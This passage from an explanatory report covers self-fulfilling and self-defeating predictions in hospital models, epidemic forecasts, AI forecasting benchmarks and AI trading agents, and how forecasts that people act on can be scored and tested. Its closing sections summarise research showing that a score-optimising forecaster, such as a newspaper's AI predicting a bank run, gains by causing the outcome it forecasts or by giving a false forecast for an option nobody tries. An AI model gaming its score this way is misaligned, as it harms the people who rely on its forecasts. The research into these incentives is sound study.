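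When both models were in use, acting on one model's prediction could change a patient's condition and make the other model's prediction out of date. This had little effect when doctors acted on 10% of correct alarms. When they acted on 75%, the effective accuracy of the kidney model fell from 45% to 33%, and that of the mortality model from 49% to 35%. These figures count every outdated prediction as a failure, even if it was right.

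Refusing to retrain a model is no solution, because patients and treatments also change for reasons unrelated to the model's forecasts. For example, according to ACP Internist, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much during the first wave of COVID-19 that one hospital temporarily switched them off.

Measurements from models in live use are much scarcer than simulations. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of performance over time use research datasets. Its researchers tracked two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center month by month, one for readmissions and one for suicidal behaviour, using predictions the hospital had stored at the time. Such records can show that a model's performance has changed, but not whether doctors' responses to the predictions caused the change.

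Developers in Scotland faced this problem when they updated SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that general practitioners could already see the third version and might act on it while the fourth was in development. If a practitioner saw a high score and kept the patient out of hospital, the new version could learn to score similar patients as low risk. Replacing the old score with the new one would then remove the warning that had kept these patients out of hospital.

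### Accurate models that harm patients

A hospital model can also fulfil its own predictions. In their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note that predicting a patient's death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, whereas predicting readmission prompts them to prevent it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients while its accuracy appears to improve. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and decides to treat only patients with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

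Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of the second group do. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months. Yet the model seems to get better at telling survivors from the rest. A standard measure of this ability, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because decisions based on the model have widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

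A model can appear less accurate when doctors treat the patients at greatest risk. For example, one group might have a 30% chance of a heart attack and an equally large group a 10% chance. If doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves their risk, the model's AUC for predicting heart attacks falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC alone might withdraw it even though it had helped doctors prevent heart attacks.

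In both examples, a calibration check would show that something had changed, because 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived instead of the predicted 40%, and 15% of high-risk patients had heart attacks instead of 30%. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed no one's treatment or the changes did not affect outcomes. A fixed-point forecast, which is right only after people react to it, can still change treatment and be calibrated in use, but it would have failed a test on records from before it was introduced.

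The proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. They show that a model can be accurate and still cause harm, but they don't establish how many hospital models do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI seems to focus on predictive performance. If that means the AUC, monitoring would miss the radiotherapy problem.

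Retraining can make a self-fulfilling model more extreme. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After enough such deaths, retraining pushes the predicted survival of similar patients further below the cutoff. The hospital's records would not show how many of them ECMO could have saved.

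### Epidemic projections

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow it. A week later the government ordered a lockdown. In a philosophical analysis of the model, Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues (2021) argue that it may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They conclude that such influence can make an epidemic model less accurate as a predictor but more successful in another sense, because it changes the course of the epidemic.

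This is an interpretation, and the death toll can't confirm it. The projection was conditional on people doing nothing, but they did act. They might have changed their behaviour without the projection, since they could see overwhelmed Italian hospitals on the news, and the government had other advice. The model could also have been wrong about how fast the virus would spread or how many of the infected would die.

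The same uncertainty surrounds a 2014 projection that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The whole epidemic had fewer than 30,000 reported cases. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online essay, quotes an account that calls the projection a gross overestimate but also a "call to arms" that helped set off the international response.

Exponential growth makes it easy to give a published projection too much credit. Suppose 5,000 people have caught a disease and forecasters, believing that cases double every 20 days, project 1.28 million cases after 160 days. The actual total is 30,000, and the forecasters say their warning prevented the other 1.25 million. But suppose cases were really doubling every 30 days, which would have led to about 200,000 without any response, and measures already under way would have held the total to 50,000.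 Then about 1.08 million of the gap comes from overestimating the growth rate, about 150,000 from the existing measures, and at most 20,000 from the warning.

| Source of the gap | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong doubling time | 1,080,000 |
| Measures that would have happened anyway | 150,000 |
| Response to the published projection | 20,000 |

The warning still prevented 20,000 cases, which could easily justify publishing it. But the public record would contain only the projection of 1.28 million and the outcome of 30,000. The two middle figures, 200,000 and 50,000, are for epidemics that never happened, so researchers can only estimate them. Even if they knew the doubling time exactly, they would still have to work out which measures people took because of the projection.

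Góis and colleagues cite van Basshuysen and colleagues for the concern that people may lose trust in forecasters whose projections failed only because the public acted on them.

Góis and colleagues also found, in a theoretical model, that a forecaster who aims only for accuracy can lead a group into disaster. Imagine ten people who are safe if at least five of them take a precaution that requires effort. Each person believes the published forecast and takes the precaution only if exactly four others are expected to. If the forecast says that eight will take it, everyone feels safe without it, and nobody takes it. The forecaster learns from this and predicts that nobody will take it next time. Each person then thinks that acting alone would be pointless, so the forecast comes true in that round and every later one.

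A forecast that exactly five named people will take the precaution would also come true, and it would keep the group safe. But the forecaster finds it only by luck. If the first forecast is a coin flip for each person, the chance of starting with exactly five is about 25%, and every other start leads to a forecast that nobody will act. With 100 people and a threshold of 50, the chance is 8%. Real people don't calculate so strictly, and many take precautions for other reasons. In simulations where people trusted the forecasts less rigidly, Góis and colleagues got more people to cooperate by training the forecaster to improve the group's welfare as well, though this made the forecasts less accurate. That limits the approach, because people in their model stop listening to a forecaster that is wrong too often.

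## What current AI forecasters know and how alike they are

AI forecasts could defeat themselves on a large scale if they are accurate enough for people to act on, different models give much the same answers, and many people use them. Accuracy isn't strictly necessary, because people also act on bad forecasts, but few will keep paying for forecasts that lose them money.

### Level with the best human forecasters

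In ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasting, AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. Software generates half of each round's 500 questions from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%.

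Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, are the human standard for AI forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between their scores would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute described them as more consistent with parity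 than with AI being better.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each answered once. The AI systems have since answered other questions, so the institute compares the two groups by adjusting for how hard each question was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

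A contest with new human forecasts gives a similar result to ForecastBench. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits AI forecasting bots against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. They had won by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

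*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. These include conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When readers will react to a forecast, the forecaster always has to answer a conditional question, because the right forecast depends on what happens if people see it.

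### How much comes from the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. The institute had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repeat the market. This matters for self-defeat because a forecast that only repeats the market price gives nobody a reason to trade, so it has no advantage to lose.

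In *The Copier Line*, an analysis on an online forum, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect score is 100, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
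| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have scored better by repeating the market price than by adjusting it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster that simply copied the price. Some anonymous entries also stayed very close to the market, and the closest was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. This doesn't prove copying, because half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would give a similar answer.

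Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than "the price they were handed" and none did significantly better, after a correction for multiple tests. But the scores behind this figure compare each forecast with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Some entries that did worse than the newer price may have improved on the older one. The count of 204 out of 273 uses the price in the prompt and is less damning.

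Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market convincingly. Taken alone, each result would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi because it topped a leaderboard that probably included many of the same questions. The best of several hundred entries will usually have had some luck. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. If copying is a reason to discount AI scores on these questions, it also applies to the human scores.

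Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. According to its explanation before the April 2026 decision, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve normally decides eight times a year, so the test, which began in November 2024, covers only about 14 decisions, most of which were easy to predict a week ahead.

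### Worse than the market, but useful to it

A better way to test whether an AI forecaster adds new information is to combine its forecast with the market price and check whether the result is more accurate than the price alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *AIA Forecaster*, at an AI lab belonging to the hedge fund Bridgewater. In their system, ten agents research each question separately. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and searches for facts that would settle them. A formula then moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

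They tested it on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates for each. Each market had at least 5,000 contracts traded, so its prices were harder to beat than those of small markets.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| About one-third AIA Forecaster, two-thirds market price | 0.106 |

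Combining the AIA Forecaster with the market beat the market alone, although the AIA Forecaster did worse than the market by itself, because the two made partly different mistakes. For example, if an event has a 60% chance, the market's forecast is 50% and the AI's is 80%, the market is closer. But an average that gives the market two-thirds of the weight is 60%.

Alur and colleagues ran the test after these events were over, and they estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing the suspicious results from a similar test hardly changed the score. They also ran the system on live markets in August 2025 and blocked its access to prediction-market prices. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the system scored 0.100 and the market prices scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be luck.

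The AIA Forecaster therefore had useful information that the market price lacked, at least in 2025. But the one-third weight can change. If enough traders bet on the combined forecast, the price will move to it, and anyone who then gives the AI's forecast another one-third weight will overshoot. Alur and colleagues warn that widely available AI forecasters may make later prediction harder in settings such as financial markets.

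### Errors in common

Separate AI forecasters gave nearly the same answers to two unusual questions. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, systems from FutureSearch and Preseen put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. For the chance of a particular treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, the two systems' estimates were 1% and 2.2%. The agreement might come from similar models or from good judgement, and two questions aren't enough to tell which.

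*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were known. Each model gave one probability per question without searching for information. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the mean. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

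Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the effective-number formula used for simulated agents (Spiro gives 1.3). But this measure exaggerates how much bias the models share. Two forecasters who knew the exact chance of every event would have perfectly correlated errors, because an unlikely event that happened would surprise both equally. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events. A rough way to remove that part is to treat the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, which were much more accurate than the models', as the true chances. Applied to Spiro's figures, this gives a correlation of about 0.5 for the remaining errors, which still makes three models equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research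 and not from these questions.

Begin and colleagues reported that ten copies of a model in simulated markets were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That result is even less representative, because the questions weren't about future events. When they compared small models from four families, the correlation was 0.40 between models and 0.68 between copies. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy. Commercial forecasting systems may similarly differ because each company adds its own instructions and searches. But many use the same few commercial models, which limits how different they can be.

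Results from the Metaculus contest hint that bots still share errors in practice. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the professionals, much worse than the team of ten. Many of the other bots were presumably weak forecasters, but if their errors had been independent, combining so many forecasts should have cancelled out most of the errors.

For crowding, it doesn't matter much whether models agree because they share a mistake or because they are all correct. As AI forecasters improve, they should agree more, since two forecasts close to the true probability are also close to each other. Developers can reduce shared bias by making models more varied, but they can't make several excellent forecasters disagree often without making some of them worse.

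### Has AI changed what human forecasters think?

Errors that AI models share could spread to people who consult them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after the start of February 2023. The crowd moved slightly towards the AI forecasts. But both AI and human forecasts tend to move towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant effect of AI on the crowd (p = 0.36).

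The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed one. Its timing makes it a poor guide to the present, because in early February 2023 ChatGPT had been available for about two months and the models whose errors Spiro measured did not exist yet. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, so they are probably less likely than most people to accept a chatbot's answer without question.

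A third part of the study suggests that the models may instead have learned the bias from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors on five subjects followed almost the same pattern as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87). Both overestimated the chance of technological developments by about 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, but that could be chance, because there were only 60 later questions across the five subjects.

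If models mainly repeat human mistakes, their effect on a crowd is harder to notice than if they introduced new ones. A person with a common bias may meet a colleague who disagrees, but consulting a model with the same bias will only make that person more confident. As Spiro suggests, the best way to measure this would be to randomly give some forecasters access to AI.

### Who bets and trades on AI forecasts

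Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 real-money accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That number doesn't show how much money the agents control or how many use the same model. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of 15 published designs for trading agents use models from one family, which would make φ large for that family if investors copied the designs. In June 2026, Democrats on a congressional committee sent the American securities regulator 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they would make correlated trades.

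There is also indirect evidence that investors are trading more alike. *Unanimously Bullish*, a November 2026 paper on bias in AI trading signals, cites a study which found that orders for shares in hard-to-understand companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. According to the paper, one would expect this if more investors were relying on the same models. Other changes in the market could have had the same effect.

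In prediction markets, most evidence about AI profits comes from people selling AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. These are anecdotes, and founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it. The first founder didn't expect to repeat his success, because he said his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for it.

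His explanation is plausible, because prediction markets on most serious subjects are small. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) by the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, found that sports made up about 90% of trading on Kalshi. Among the Kalshi and Polymarket markets that he judged potentially useful to the public, the median had only about $42,000 of trading. A trader with $35 can bet on a mistaken price without moving it, but a trader with $2 million would correct the price before betting much of that money. Profits would therefore shrink as this trader grew, even without rivals.

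If AI traders were correcting many mistaken prices, these markets should also have become more accurate. The Asterisk analysis, whose data ended in March 2026, found that accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. This suggests that AI traders had not yet had a large effect, although the mix of questions may have changed, and the systems that matched superforecasters came later. To find out whether AI traders' profits are shrinking, researchers would need to track many traders' accounts over time, including those of traders who lost money and left.

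Betting and trading may also be a small part of how people use AI forecasts. The Asterisk analysis points out that people who ask a chatbot about the risks in a business plan, or whether a new tariff will survive in court, are asking for a forecast even if the answer contains no probability. Each answer goes to one person, so nobody sees that thousands of others have received similar advice. These implicit forecasts could be much more widely used than AI trading, but no public record shows which forecasts chatbots gave or what people did as a result.

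### Trading agents without an edge

Stock-trading agents have a weaker record than forecasters on ForecastBench. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models from four companies in a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Every fifth trading day, each agent saw prices, indicators and news for 56 large American companies and could trade their shares. The benchmark showed each headline only after the minute it was published. This precaution matters because a simple rule for trading on company announcements earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang matched them by exact publication time. Xia and colleagues found that only 50 of 80 studies of trading agents reported keeping their training and test periods in the right order, so some published profits may also depend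 on information that arrived too late to use.

Wang split each agent's return into two parts. The first was what the agent would have earned just by holding the market and favouring certain types of company, such as small or fast-growing ones. The second was the excess return from its choice of individual shares. In the median run, the first part accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant excess return, and the average excess return was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Replacing each share an agent traded with a random one from the same industry gave results about as good.

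The simplest explanation for the result is that the agents had no useful skill at this task. Five of the models regularly bought shares with good news, but the news had almost no relation to returns over the next week. Giving two of the models another company's headlines, or none, did not significantly reduce their returns. Crowding among these agents can't explain the result, because each one traded alone in a backtest and no agent's purchases could affect another's. There was also hardly any AI trading of this kind in the real market to compete away the profits in 2020 and most of 2022.

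Competition may still have affected the 2026 results. If real investors with AI tools had already traded on the news, the agents would have had less to gain at the recorded prices. That would fit the falling profits of the GPT-4 headline strategy, although it held shares for a day and profited most from small companies, where prices react more slowly. Wang's results also don't rule out skill in better systems. He tested small and mid-size models, and a single run would have needed an excess return of about 14% a year to be statistically significant.

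The agents behaved alike even though they had no edge. In 2020, they held on average 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Crowding requires similar decisions and a lot of money, but not good forecasts. If agents like these had managed a large part of the market in March 2020, they would have been selling at the same time and could have made the crash worse.

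### From a private score to a public forecast

A high score on ForecastBench doesn't guarantee that a forecast will stay useful when many people act on it, because the scored forecasts are usually private.

Suppose a prediction market prices an event at 60 cents, while an AI system correctly puts the chance at 70%. The table compares the system's position when it alone has the forecast with its position after other traders have acted on the same forecast.

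| | Only one trader has the forecast | Many traders have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 70% | 70% |
| Market price | 60 cents | 70 cents |
| Expected Brier score of the AI | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Expected Brier score of the market | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Expected profit on a contract that pays $1 | 10 cents | 0 |

As with the $40 share, the forecast stays accurate but its users no longer profit from it. The system also no longer beats the market's Brier score, although it has become no worse at forecasting.

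Whoever first uses a better AI forecaster could have a large advantage until other traders catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* makes a rough guess that the best possible AI forecaster might give an average forecast of 54% to 62% for events that skilled human traders price at 50% and that then happen. An AI would reach the 54% average by correctly forecasting 64% for half of all events priced at 50%, and 36% for the other half. The first trader to use that AI could expect to earn 14 cents on each 50-cent contract, before fees.

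On some questions, wide use of AI forecasts could make them less accurate as well as less profitable. ForecastBench included a market question on whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, an outcome that hardly any reader of a forecast could affect. The Asterisk analysis mentions a market on whether the United States would have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. An AI might correctly put the chance at 80% when nobody is paying attention to its forecast. If health departments read that forecast and vaccinate more children, the chance falls, and the forecast becomes too high unless the AI allowed for their response. A good score on questions like the Messi one is no evidence that a system can allow for such responses.

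Wide use of AI forecasters could also make their scores harder to interpret. On market questions, ForecastBench compares forecasters with the market price, which so far has mostly reflected human traders. As AI systems trade more, the price will increasingly reflect their forecasts. An AI system that copies the price would then score about the same as one whose trades had set it.

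## Ways to issue and test forecasts that people will act on

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action people might take. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios, without predicting which one governments will choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how this can help when no single forecast would be right. In its example, a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a COVID-19 wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Any single number is wrong, as in the town with flood barriers, but a forecaster who predicts a wave without distancing and no wave with it is right whatever the government does.

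Conditional forecasts therefore protect accuracy, but only if they affect the outcome solely through the actions they list. Boeken and colleagues proved that if a forecaster knows only which factors can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only under this condition. An inflation forecast for each possible interest rate might not meet it, because firms that read the forecast may raise prices whatever rate the central bank sets.

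The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who gets a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. If the forecast is that he won't enjoy a restaurant, he may order something cheap there, so the forecast still affects his meal. But the list can also be too long. Góis and colleagues note that the public may ignore a message that covers too many scenarios.

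A conditional forecast can be more useful than a fixed-point forecast, which comes true when people act on it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. A prediction of 30% might come true because it leads to mild treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. But the doctor would make a better decision knowing both the 50% and the 10% risks.

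### Checking the option nobody took

Events can test only the forecast for the option that people chose. In an example from Hudson, 90% of a certain type of patient die without extra care and 20% die with it. If a forecaster mistakenly believes that 95% die even with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. Then 90% of the patients die, as forecast, and nothing in the hospital's records shows that the 95% was wrong.

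The same problem affects decision markets, in which people trade on the expected results of each option and a rule turns the final prices into a decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organiser always picks the option with the best forecast, traders may gain by misreporting their beliefs.

Choosing at random some of the time solves this. Suppose the hospital gives a randomly chosen 90% of patients the option with the better forecast and the other 10% the alternative. It then divides the forecaster's error for each patient by that patient's chance of getting the option they received, either 0.9 or 0.1. This gives results for the rarer option more weight, exactly offsetting their rarity. The forecaster gains equally from accuracy on both options and gains nothing by influencing which one the hospital prefers. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if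 every option has some chance of being chosen and the organiser knows those chances.

Here the repair would cause seven extra deaths per 100 patients if care were withheld from 10% of them. Withholding care from only 1% would cut this to 0.7, but each untreated patient's result would then count a hundredfold, so the forecaster's score would depend mostly on luck with a few patients. Hudson also doubts that people can commit to choosing terrible options at random.

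*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes judging forecasts for untried options by comparing them with other experts' forecasts instead of with outcomes. The decision-maker can then always take the option that looks best. But if the experts share a mistake, as AI models often do, comparing their forecasts won't reveal it.

### Sealed forecasts and holdouts

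A forecaster can also make her forecasts testable again by leaving them with a third party who opens them after the events. Nobody can then react to them, so a miss can't be the result of people heeding a warning. The test needs many events, since one success may be luck. It also needs a complete record of her forecasts. Otherwise, she could tell half her clients that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then point only to the forecast that came true.

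A sealed test measures only skill at private forecasting, so passing it doesn't show that a forecast would stay accurate or profitable once many people acted on it.

Boeken and colleagues mention that some COVID-19 forecasters kept their published forecasts to horizons so short that new health measures could hardly affect the outcome. The short horizons make the forecasts testable but leave readers little time to act.

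When predictions are about individuals, researchers can withhold them for a random sample of people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose giving doctors no risk score for a random group of patients, called a holdout set, who receive the usual care. Developers then update the score using only this group, because training on patients whom the score helped would distort it. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

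Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used the example of ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a small risk itself, so doctors want to give it only to women who need it. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update to the score every five years, the best holdout, the group of women who get no score, was 10,271 of 400,000 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A smaller holdout would make the next version of the score less accurate for everyone else, and a larger one would leave more women without a score. A second method gave a best size of 13,313, with almost the same expected total of about 8,170 pre-eclampsia cases over five years. By a calculation from their figures, going without the score would cause roughly 15 to 30 extra cases among the women in the holdout. The estimates depend partly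 on synthetic data because they didn't have the original records.

The larger the population, the smaller the share of it that a holdout needs. Under certain assumptions, a population 100 times as large needs a holdout only about 10 times as large. In practice, doctors may learn which patients the score tends to flag and apply that knowledge to the holdout group. Assigning each doctor only to patients with scores or only to patients without them would reduce this problem.

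Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a score from a few patients can be more ethical than letting the score get worse for everyone. They accept that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. They find withholding scores easier to justify for conditions that aren't life-threatening and that doctors usually spot anyway, such as tooth decay.

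Withholding a warning of imminent danger is clearly unacceptable. A forecaster who expects a dam to fail tomorrow can't seal the forecast to get a clean test, and an authority can't keep the alarm from a random tenth of the villages. They have to test the forecaster's accuracy beforehand, on forecasts of river levels that threaten nobody. They can still randomise details of the warning when they really don't know which option is better. For example, they can test which of two wordings gets more people to leave.

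### Scores that reward influence

Forecasters whose pay, ranking or training depends on a score have a reason to give whatever forecast scores best. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome can never expect to do better than by reporting what she believes. The Brier score is proper. If she believes that the chance of rain is q and reports p, her expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

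The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second comes from the unpredictability of the weather, which she can't change. If q is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%, and lower is better.

A forecaster who can influence q can also reduce the second term by making the event closer to certain or impossible. The video platform did this when it predicted that nobody would watch a clip. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that, for smooth proper scoring rules and a broad class of randomly drawn responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

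In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table applies the Brier score to the paper's formula.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
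| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who wanted only the best score would announce that a run was certain, and would cause one about 95% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the actual chance by at most half the slope of the response. (They give the limit as the slope divided by √2 because they measure distance across the probabilities of both outcomes.) If each extra point in the forecast moves the actual chance by at most 0.2 points (a slope of 0.2), the forecast is off by at most 10 percentage points and is at most 12.5 points from the fixed point. In their simulations, the largest errors reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was 0.10 on their measure of distance.

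For yes-or-no events, special scoring rules can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes become absurd. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Boeken and colleagues suggest another way to remove the reward for influence: penalising only the gap between p and q, the first term of the Brier formula. The organiser can estimate q from the results if the same forecast applies to many similar cases. This could work for a hospital with hundreds of similar patients, but not for a single election.

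Ordinary retraining and other training methods that treat outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast don't reward the AI for influencing outcomes either. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, these methods lead to fixed points without favouring any particular one. Whether the bank survives may then depend on the AI's first forecast.

Another approach is to pay the forecaster for results, such as a fixed sum for each patient who survives. The forecaster then wants the hospital to make the best choice, but any forecast that leads to that choice earns the same, however inaccurate it is. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy fixes this if the options differ enough in value. Someone must first put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. Experts may also have their own stake in the decision, as when a surgeon earns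 more if the hospital operates. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on decision markets assumed experts had no such stake.

### Making forecasters compete

Conditional forecasts don't remove a forecaster's incentive to steer people's choices. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and falsely forecasts a terrible jam there. Drivers all take Route B, which is easier to predict, so nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false.

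The hospital example shows how such a lie can improve a lone forecaster's score. If she is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, 20% of patients die, and her expected Brier score is 0.16. If she falsely claims that 95% would die even with the care, the hospital withholds it. Her honest forecast that 90% will die without the care then gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.09, but 70 more patients in every 100 die.

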